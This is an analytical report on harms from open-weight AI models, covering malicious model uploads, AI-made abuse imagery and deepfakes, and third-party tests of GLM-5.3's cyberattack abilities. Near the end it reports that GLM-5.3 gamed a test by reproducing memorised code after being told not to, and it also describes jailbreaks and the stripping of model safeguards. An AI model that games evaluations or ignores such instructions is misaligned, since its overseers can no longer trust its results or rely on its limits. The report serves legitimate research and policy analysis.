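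Moderators can judge how a model is marketed more easily than what it can do. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that are designed for, or promote, using AI to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its owner configured and marketed it. GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. This approach protects legitimate work, but an uploader can sometimes avoid removal by describing the same model more carefully.

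Platforms may leave harmful tools up even when their rules clearly forbid them. Hugging Face forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", yet Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found tools for making sexual images of that official and other senior US politicians. Hugging Face removed some of them after press reports but left others up.

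Hugging Face also runs Spaces, online demonstrations that let people try models in a browser. Because the models run on a hosted service, someone could add filters and monitoring even though the weights are public, so public weights can't explain why a Space lacks these safeguards. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, found evidence of moderation in just 3 percent of the Spaces it audited. According to *Hugging Face sob fogo cruzado*, an article Ubirata Online relayed from the news agency AFP, Hugging Face said it took the report seriously but disputed the claim of a systemic lack of moderation. It argued that the method produced many false positives, so the true share of moderated Spaces may be higher.

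### Modified copies that carry malware

Model developers seldom offer a version without safeguards, so people who want one usually have to trust a stranger's upload. Some criminals take advantage of this. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious ones. Two hid a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other three targeted AI agents that can run commands for their users. Most of the five had names promising an uncensored model.

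The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total. The title refers to victims, but Düzgün acknowledges that fewer users may have been affected, since Hugging Face counts downloads, not users. Five in more than three million repositories is also a very low rate. However, the scan found malware in a single popular file format and doesn't rule out other kinds elsewhere on the platform.

Criminals also imitate official models. In spring 2026, someone posted a fake version of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI open-weight model for finding and masking personal information. The fake copied the original's description and stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, before the platform disabled it. The attackers are suspected of inflating the download count to make the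 model look trustworthy. The security company HiddenLayer found six more repositories with similar malware, including one labelled uncensored.

Hugging Face works with a security company, Protect AI, to scan models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to eSafety's public guide *Hugging Face*. This helps, but Düzgün warns that antivirus programs can miss malware of the kind found in November. A person who uses a closed model through its official website avoids this danger because they don't have to install a model file.

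### Why a recall doesn't work

Everyone involved except the attacker would want a model file containing malware removed, yet removal was incomplete. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports finding a file identical to one from those repositories on Ollama, another source of downloadable models, where the page showed 173 downloads. The files also remained on the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

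A model that people want to keep is even harder to remove. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. Many of these models had been used to make pornography of people without their consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, which helped users organise to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, and that an archive site linked to the copies.

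A developer that discovers a fault in its own model after releasing the weights faces the same difficulty. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, the closed GPT-4o and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and users of its service got it without having to do anything. Casper and colleagues don't report a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b. If one came to light, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the copies already downloaded would still work.

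Taking a model down can still reduce harm. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when platforms stop serving it. Someone with little technical skill may give up if the usual sites no longer list it. But the developer of the removal program told NPR that he was preparing to keep the program available if platforms banned the models made with it.

### How breaches of closed models differ

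Closed models can be abused too, which some people see as a reason not to single out open ones. Users have tricked popular chatbots into answering forbidden questions by phrasing the questions as poems. NPR notes that people have used chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence and create fake images of child sexual abuse. The twenty-cent attack from 2023 worked on a closed model, through a service OpenAI sold. Gomes concludes that restricting the distribution of weights addresses one way to remove safeguards and leaves "the more fundamental vulnerability untouched".

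Keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, as Gomes argues, but it does let the developer respond after a breach, which Gomes doesn't address. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service, the altered model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect the training data, test the altered model, filter its answers or delete it. It can also stop offering fine-tuning for its most dangerous models. Someone who alters an open model keeps the result and can pass it on.

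| What goes wrong | What the developer of a closed model can do | What the developer of an open model can do |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt gets past the refusals | Retrain the model or add a filter for all users | Publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| Someone uses the model for a crime | Look for signs of it in the records and close the account | Nothing, unless someone else reports the crime |
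| Someone fine-tunes the refusals away | Delete the altered model and tighten the rules for fine-tuning | Ask platforms to remove the copies they host |
| The model turns out to be harmful | Go back to an earlier version or shut the service down | Stop distributing the model and warn its users |

The developer of a closed model can respond to misuse only after noticing it, and monitoring misses some of it. The developer also can't take back an answer that a user has already read, and banned users may return under new names. A closed model whose developer seldom checks for misuse may offer the public little more protection than an open one.

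Fixing a closed model at least forces attackers to start again, because prompts that used to work may stop working. An open model without refusals works for as long as someone keeps the file, and its user doesn't need any skill at tricking it.

The best closed models are still more capable, so a brief breach of one could do more damage than permanent access to a weaker open model.

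## Documented misuse of open and leaked models

The best-documented harm from public weights is the use of open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. The evidence on fraud and cybercrime is weaker, because investigators can seldom tell which model a criminal used, and the evidence on extremism is weaker still. Developers deliberately released the image generators that researchers have tied to sexual abuse, Stable Diffusion and Flux, whereas LLaMA leaked.

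### Sexual images of children

The most regular counts of AI-made child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity and one of the few hotlines allowed to search for abuse material as well as act on reports from the public. Its analysts assess whether each image or video is illegal under UK law and work to get illegal material taken down. They began watching for AI-made material in early 2023, and the charity published its first report on it that October. Its July 2024 report described the first entirely synthetic videos, which flickered and moved so jerkily that analysts could easily tell them from real footage. By the time IWF published *Harm without limits* in 2026, realistic videos had become commonplace.

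The table shows how much realistic AI-made abuse material the analysts found. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and the still-image counts are its totals minus the videos. The 2026 figure covers only still images and comes from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), which took it from the Guardian.

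| Period | Reports containing such material | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | About 4,600 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | No figure | 6,310 | No figure |

There were more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, a comparison that news coverage stressed in October 2026. But 2025 was a low year for still images, with about a third fewer than 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be far above those of both earlier years. The analysts have the impression that some producers switched from images to video in 2025, although the charity doesn't record this.

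The IWF acknowledges that its totals also depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports. Nobody knows how much of the growth reflects better searching. The analysts may count the most convincing fakes as photographs, because they class an item as AI-made only if its source or metadata indicates this. The true number of AI-made items is therefore probably higher. AI-made material is still a small part of all the abuse material the charity finds.

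The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) placed 65 percent of the AI-made videos from 2025 in the most severe category under UK law, which includes rape and sadism, compared with 43 percent of other illegal videos. Of the AI-made images for which analysts recorded the child's sex, 97 percent showed girls.

Many of these images show real children. The charity has found freely downloadable models that offenders trained on pictures of a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser filmed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders can still make new images of her. The material also slows investigators, because they have to work out whether a child in a picture exists and needs rescuing. Some defendants may claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-made, though such arguments are still uncommon.

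The modified models themselves are the best evidence that open models are involved. In December 2025, analysts counted 202 models on one dark web forum (a site reachable only with software that hides users' identities), including some that reproduce the faces of identified victims. Offenders make such models by fine-tuning an existing image generator, which requires access to its weights, and share them as files that work offline.

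The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). This is the judgement of experienced analysts, and the charity gives no figure for the share of images that came from open models. It reports that some dark web forums warn members against hosted generators such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and ban people who try to use them, for fear that a company could identify users. This suggests that monitoring deters at least some offenders from using hosted models, and that open models let them avoid it.

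However, those forums attract people who care a great deal about anonymity, and other people behave differently. Analysts also found AI companion websites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and could generate illegal images. Members of the public reached some of these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. IWF doesn't say whether the sites run open models or pay for access to closed ones. The operators could add filters to either kind, so they are at fault in both cases.

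Several other findings show how common the harm is but don't identify the models used, so they don't establish that open models were involved. A study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child protection network ECPAT, which IWF cites, estimated that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In February 2025, police from 19 countries identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in an operation against a group that distributed entirely AI-made material. In the first half of 2026, a removal service received 420 reports from British children about sexual images they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that people may have made some of these images with ordinary image editing.

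Developers released several open video models in 2025, and analysts saw offenders adopt them immediately. IWF says this "may also have contributed" to the increase from 13 videos to 3,443, but the link, though plausible, is unproven.

### Abuse images in the training data of Stable Diffusion

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that some open image generators had been trained on real images of child abuse. The images were in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of captioned images from the web. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, probably the best-known family of open image models, was trained on this dataset.

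David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, began the search that September. Fortune (2023) reported that another researcher had alerted him after noticing suspicious words in the captions. Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that finds pictures similar to ones already on file. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024), he found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images, about a third of them confirmed. PhotoDNA can't recognise abuse images that aren't on file, so there may have been more. Thiel scanned only LAION's dataset, and others may contain similar material.

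The investigation confirmed that the training data contained child abuse images, but their effect on the models is uncertain. Hendrix (2023) raised the concern in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the images had helped generators produce realistic fakes. However, the confirmed images number about a thousand out of several billion, and a model can also produce abuse images by combining other things it has learned. Removing the images is right for the sake of the children in them, but it may do little to stop a model from making new ones.

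The problem extends beyond open models. The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators* notes that Google had also used LAION's data for its image models Parti and Imagen. Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public, but outsiders can't check a company's secret datasets.

Openness made the fault easier to find but much harder to correct. LAION took its dataset offline and later republished it without thousands of the links, but this did not change models already trained on the old version. The Stanford report also called for people to stop distributing generators based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. About a year later, people were still downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

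### Deepfake models of adults

That download figure comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study. The researchers searched for public models that generate deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people. They made no images, for ethical reasons, and relied on each model's name, labels, description and download count.

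By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models with the label "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models of real people. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a new open image model. They reached almost 2,400 in December. A few people uploaded many of the models, including one user who uploaded 975. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed just one.

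The "celebrities" targeted include people who are not famous. More than 1,000 of the models had labels linking their subject to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

To check who the targets were, Hawkins and colleagues then sorted by hand 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those that hardly anyone used. Nearly 2,100 were deepfake models, and 96 percent of these depicted women. The researchers judged sex from names, which is imprecise for individuals but can hardly explain such a lopsided result. They found no sign in any model's description that the person depicted had agreed.

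This study is the most direct proof here that open models were involved, since it counted only modified open models. It shows less about the damage done, because a single model can produce any number of images, and someone who downloads it may produce none. Not all the images are sexual. About 15 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the label "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit one. But Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet, and many of the descriptions hinted at sexual use. The count also leaves out models that people share privately.

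At the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found fewer than 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. The two counts aren't strictly comparable because Hawkins and colleagues searched only for versions of two model families, but the ban clearly shifted part of the problem from Civitai to Hugging Face.

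Platforms can do more to prevent misuse when they try. The researchers found no models on Civitai for generating realistic images of children, which the site forbids. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images and was removing five to ten a month. Offenders could still turn to the dark web, but this enforcement kept casual visitors to a popular site from coming across such models.

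### Fraud and cybercrime

It is much harder to show that a criminal used an open model for fraud or hacking than for deepfakes. A deepfake model is named for its purpose, but nothing in a fraudulent email reveals whether a model wrote it, or which one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented but finds little systematic data on how common or serious it is.

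According to the same report, more evidence emerged in 2025 of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses, which mostly cover closed models because a company can examine activity on its own service in detail.

NTIA's *Public Safety* describes a case from 2024 in which Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details. This is only a suspicion, because the wording doesn't establish that the attackers used the model or that they needed it to succeed. The agency expected fraudulent messages to be attackers' most significant use of open models in the near term, and it thought some hackers wouldn't bother to replace methods that already worked. The second point is weaker now because open models have since become much better at hacking in laboratory tests.

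More recently, in the NPR story on models without safeguards, WXXI News described an exchange that the company Alice had found on a cybercrime forum. One user wanted to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a program that removes safeguards from open models. It is unclear from the story whether anyone made the calls.

Chatbots that criminals sell to one another are even harder to trace. The seller may run a modified open model, or send customers' requests to a closed model through an ordinary account, using a prompt that gets around its refusals. In either case, customers see only the seller's website, and even investigators who identify the product may not know which model it is based on. The difference matters for prevention because only a closed model's developer could shut the product down. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate what their products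 can do, so their advertisements are poor evidence of harm.

### Extremism

The evidence on extremism is thinner. WXXI News reports one case, which the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found in a chat room for Islamic State supporters. A participant claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States.

Nobody has confirmed that this happened. People in such chat rooms may boast, and the participant didn't name a model. "Uncensored" suggests an open model with its refusals removed, but people also use the word for some hosted services. It is unclear from the story whether the answer was correct or whether the person took any further step. At most, the case shows that at least one sympathiser knew such models existed and thought them worth mentioning.

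American politicians have reacted more strongly than this record alone would justify. In late April 2026, members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of modified models by NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that people could use such models to "build weapons of mass destruction". A demonstration can't show whether extremists are asking such models for help, and it takes tests of biological and chemical risk to find out whether the answers would work.

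This kind of misuse is better documented for closed models, since the same NPR story reports that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence. Far more people use these chatbots, and their developers keep records that can come to light after an attack, so the better documentation doesn't show that violent people prefer closed models.

### Why incident counts can't be compared

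Nearly everything known about the misuse of closed models depends on developers' server records. When Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying Claude, for example, it could count the exchanges and fraudulent accounts because all the traffic had passed through its servers. If someone had misused GLM-5.3 just as often on a private computer, its developer, Zhipu, would have had no record of it. NTIA likewise observed in 2024 that misuse of public weights is hard to monitor unless the user uploads the modified model.

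Suppose that criminals misuse an open model and a closed one 1,000 times each. The closed model's developer detects and publishes 300 of its cases. Misuse of the open model becomes known only when the police happen to seize and examine a computer, which they do in ten cases. Anyone comparing the published incidents would think the closed model thirty times as dangerous. These numbers are invented, but published incident counts do have this bias, and it grows as the developers of closed models get better at monitoring.

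The record of misuse for closed models also has gaps. Companies decide which kinds of misuse to look for and which cases to publish, so a company that rarely looks will seem to have a safe product.

Abuse imagery dominates the record partly because offenders share and sell the images and trade the models that produce them, and analysts can find this activity without a developer's help. Someone who asks a private model for advice on a fraud or an attack leaves nothing for them to find. But IWF says that it cannot see a substantial share of AI-made abuse material, which is on offline devices or in encrypted networks.

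A short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe. It is no evidence that they are dangerous either, since hidden misuse could be rare or common. Better figures would have to come from sources other than developers' logs. Police could record which models they find on seized computers, and investigators could record which models were used by the criminal services they shut down.

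## The release of GLM-5.3, an open model that can build cyberattacks

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu AI, a Beijing company known outside China as Z.ai, announced an open model called GLM-5.3 but held back its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's warning that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Zhipu would first spend two weeks testing it and strengthening its safeguards. Zhipu published the weights later that month. By the end of October, Anthropic, the US government's CAISI and the AI security research firm Irregular had reported on how well GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks. Criminal use of public weights leaves few traces, so tests like these are the best early evidence of what a release makes possible.

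### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Zhipu had released the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released. Overall, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. On cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system or take control of it. The model also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. However, it seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting jailbreaks and attempts to hijack it while it worked as an agent. CAISI noted that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, so this resistance mainly helps businesses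 that run it for customers.

AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 had two limits that apply to much of this research. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that AISI's simulated networks lacked the security staff who usually defend a company's network. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

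Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry's researchers suggested that Zhipu might have trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission. Zhipu didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

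According to *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's model card on Hugging Face, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement comes from post-training, the later stages in which a developer trains a base model on examples and tasks. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) describes training environments that imitate an engineer's work, where the model had to read a project's code and documentation, change the code, run tests and check the results. Zhipu says that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it expanded post-training.

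This is plausible, because programming and hacking require similar skills. It also shows why a developer can't judge a release only by what the model does when it is released. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, and a group with enough skill and computing power could have tried to train them further in the same direction.

Zhipu published its own cyber scores for GLM-5.3, along with scores for two leading closed models:

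| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding flaws (percent of 1,507 tasks) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting flaws (tasks solved out of 869, within 2 and 6 hours) | 29 and 39 | 105 and 130 | 181 and 247 | 216 and 293 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working exploit (average percent over 41 tasks) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

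By these figures, GLM-5.3 was as good as the closed models at finding flaws but well behind them at exploiting them. Its lead on CyberGym is less than one percentage point in a single run, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Its improvement over GLM-5.2 in exploiting flaws is much larger than such noise, and put it well ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3, another open model, which scored 32 percent on ExploitBench when CAISI and AISI tested it together.

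According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on an Italian technology site, Zhipu adjusted ExploitGym's time limits for each model's speed instead of using clock time. Zhipu assumed 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as much within the same limit. The method is defensible because speed also helps real attackers, but it makes the score depend partly on how fast the hosting service is.

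### What Zhipu published

noze dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days before Zhipu's own deadline, while KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 28 August. The delay therefore lasted 11 to 14 days.

Sources also disagree about the model's size. The Hugging Face page lists 753 billion weights, whereas Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie gave the size of the base as 743 billion, according to KrASIA. The difference probably depends on which parts each figure includes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions 320 billion weights and an MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people do almost anything with software. Those details belong to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Zhipu released on 26 August. IntuitionLabs explains that Flash has a different base and can also process images and video.

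The licence for the full model is close to the MIT licence but has one unusual condition. A company that offers GLM-5.3 to others as a service must pass a security review by Zhipu if it and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in any 12 months. This gives Zhipu some influence over the largest cloud companies, which could host the model for many customers at once and are the most able to run their own safety checks. Smaller hosting companies and anyone who runs the model privately don't need a review, although they are the users who worry the model's critics.

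GLM-5.3 is hard to run at home. Only about 40 billion of its weights are active for any one token, which reduces the calculation needed, but the computer still has to hold all the weights in memory. At 8 bits per weight they take up about 753 gigabytes, which would require ten of the Nvidia H100 processors described earlier. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, or a little over two bits per weight, which would fit on three H100s. Compressing a model that much usually makes it worse. Irregular tested the official version, so its results may overstate what a heavily compressed copy can do.

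Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* argues that running a modified version of GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. This is a fair objection to the idea that anyone can now use the model freely, but criminals can rent processors, and better compressed copies will make the model easier to run. Hugging Face already listed 37 compressed versions and counted 410,074 downloads of the original in a month, though downloads do not measure how many people use it.

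### Tests of working exploits

On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and estimated from several cyber benchmarks that it was about four months behind the best American models. Some of those American models were available only to vetted users, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The lag matters less to people whom Anthropic or OpenAI would turn away, because GLM-5.3 may be the strongest hacking model they can get.

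GLM-5.2 had also been about four months behind on CAISI's cyber tests, so by that measure Zhipu was keeping pace with the American companies but not closing the gap. Barry later estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, which shows how much the size of the gap depends on the choice of tests.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own results comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had shared only with trusted defenders since April. The comparison is demanding because AISI said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. The table gives Anthropic's two main counts and Irregular's from October.

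| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) | Claude Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 (14 percent) |
| Anthropic's internal benchmark, full control of a program | 4 of 100 tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, 6 of 100 |
| Irregular, attack scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a separate, different test |

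ExploitBench tests models on flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Zhipu's 54.4 percent and Anthropic's 12 percent are compatible because they measure different things. Zhipu's score includes credit for each step a model reaches on the way to an exploit, and combines the steps reached in three versions of the test. Anthropic counted only exploits that worked from start to finish. Anthropic's figure is a better guide to what an attacker would get from one attempt.

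The difference between 50 and 56 successes is too small to rank the models. If both had the same chance of success on every attempt, a gap that large would appear more than half the time. The benchmark has only 41 tasks, so the 410 attempts were presumably ten per task, and a model could get most of its successes from a few tasks it had mastered. The test supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in one well-studied program, but it can't show that the two are equally good at attacking other software.

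A success rate of 12 percent would still be useful to an attacker who can try again. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have about a 72 percent chance of producing at least one working exploit. But attempts at the same flaw are unlikely to be independent, and a model that fails once on a hard flaw will probably keep failing.

The second test is even less precise. Anthropic chose 100 tasks at random and counted how often a model could take over a program completely, making it run whatever the attacker wanted. GLM-5.3 succeeded four times, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent, and its result isn't meaningfully different from Mythos Preview's six successes. GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero. Four successes are few, but together with the large improvement on ExploitBench, they suggest that GLM-5.3 could do something earlier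 open models couldn't.

Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for new flaws. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a person's computer when they opened a malicious page. In another experiment, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known Chrome flaws. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. Anthropic ran these experiments on isolated systems and reported the new browser flaws to the software's maintainer.

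These examples show more clearly than the benchmarks how much work the model can save. However, both are successes that Anthropic chose to describe, and nobody can calculate a typical cost without knowing how many sessions failed. The researchers were professionals who knew which software to examine and could tell whether an exploit worked, so a beginner might need many hours to do what took them twenty minutes.

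Anthropic could also bypass or remove the model's safeguards cheaply, and other developers published unrestricted copies within days of its release. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber abilities available to malicious actors, but accepted that the same abilities could help defenders.

Tom's Hardware is right to mention Anthropic's commercial interest. The company sells closed models, was preparing to list its shares and was campaigning for regulation that could burden its competitors, so it benefits from a report that an open rival is powerful and poorly protected. That is a good reason to be careful with the report's choice of examples and broader conclusions, but a weaker reason to doubt its test results. CAISI had already reached a broadly similar judgement of the model's abilities, and Zhipu promotes them in its own model card. Other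 laboratories can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, which they can't do with Mythos Preview unless Anthropic gives them access.

### Attacks in several stages

Building an exploit is only one part of a cyberattack. An intruder usually has to get into one machine, find a way to others and collect the data without losing access. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

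In those three, the model started from a hacked application, reached internal services and coordinated its work across several machines. It controlled remote desktops automatically, wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed. It refused none of the 13 tasks. Anthropic found that the official version does refuse some openly malicious requests, so its refusal training is still present, but that training didn't slow the model down in Irregular's scenarios.

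GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios "at least once", which could mean only one success in each, so the result doesn't show that it would succeed reliably. It never completed the other ten. Leading closed models have done much better in Irregular's separate tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored nine out of ten, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The tests weren't identical, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the gap is too wide for differences between the tests to explain.

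This result also qualifies Anthropic's finding. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting a particular flaw, but it was far behind the newest closed models at managing a whole operation. This might not hinder a skilled attacker, who could plan the operation themselves and use the model for the difficult technical steps. Someone without those skills would depend on GLM-5.3 to manage the operation, which it does less well.

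### Answers recalled from memory

Irregular found another problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorised during training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can look for the lines that have changed, which is much easier than understanding why they are dangerous. In some runs the memorised code provided an early clue, while in others it only supported something the model had already found.

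The 80 percent refers to this test, not the 13 attack scenarios. It casts some doubt on benchmarks such as ExploitBench, because V8 is also open source and information about its flaws may have appeared in the models' training data. Zhipu took precautions against cheating in its own tests, including restricting internet access, but Irregular notes that this doesn't erase what a model has already memorised. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so the problem affects absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

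The previously unknown browser flaws Anthropic reported are better evidence of real skill, since a model can't recall a discovery nobody has published. Memory can also help attackers, because much of the world's software contains open-source code, and knowing that code well makes it easier to attack. The results would be least likely to carry over to private software the model has never seen.

In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Irregular described this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score while ignoring the rules that make the score meaningful. If a company used GLM-5.3 to check its own systems, the model might also ignore an instruction to stay away from certain machines. Irregular advised organisations to test how well the model follows such restrictions before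 giving it more access.

All three organisations tested the model under controlled conditions, and their results can't tell us how often criminals use it.

### What the two-week delay could achieve

Before the weights came out, people could use GLM-5.3 only through Zhipu's service. An article reposted by traeai describes a limited release to trusted partners, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model. If a partner had found something alarming, Zhipu could still have postponed the release of the weights further or withdrawn the model.

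Zhipu announced how long it would delay the release before it knew the test results. A company that has promised to publish in two weeks will find it awkward to break that promise, especially when customers are waiting and competitors are releasing their own models. The evaluation would have had more influence over the decision if Zhipu had tied the delay to a result, such as the model passing a test.

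Much of the protection Zhipu added to GLM-5.3 was lost when it published the weights. Baptista and Chen, writing for the news agency Reuters, list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two protect only Zhipu's own service, and Anthropic could cheaply undo the third. Two more weeks of refusal training would probably not have prevented Anthropic from doing so.

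The delay was more useful for fixing software. By 18 August, according to noze, Zhipu's public register of flaws found in its programme listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated critical or high. Researchers normally report such flaws privately so that maintainers can prepare a fix before attackers learn about them. Only 53 of the findings were public, and the rest were still secret.

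An undisclosed flaw may already be fixed, because maintainers sometimes repair flaws before anyone describes them publicly. But the weights came out seven to ten days after that count, which is hardly enough time for the volunteers who maintain open-source projects to deal with over a thousand serious reports. Users also have to install each update once it exists. Meanwhile, anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could search the same projects and perhaps find some of the same flaws.

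As noze points out, the register doesn't measure the model's own skill, because several organisations contributed to it. Clouditera Security submitted 56 percent of the findings, and two university laboratories were among the other large contributors. The register does show that Zhipu treated repair as part of the release. Zhipu also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws with GLM-5.3. Defenders could use it without buying hardware or waiting for the weights.

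OpenAI and Anthropic set a more lasting restriction by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Zhipu objects to this approach and argued at the launch that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control them. On 17 August, three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models whose cyber skills are close to the best available.

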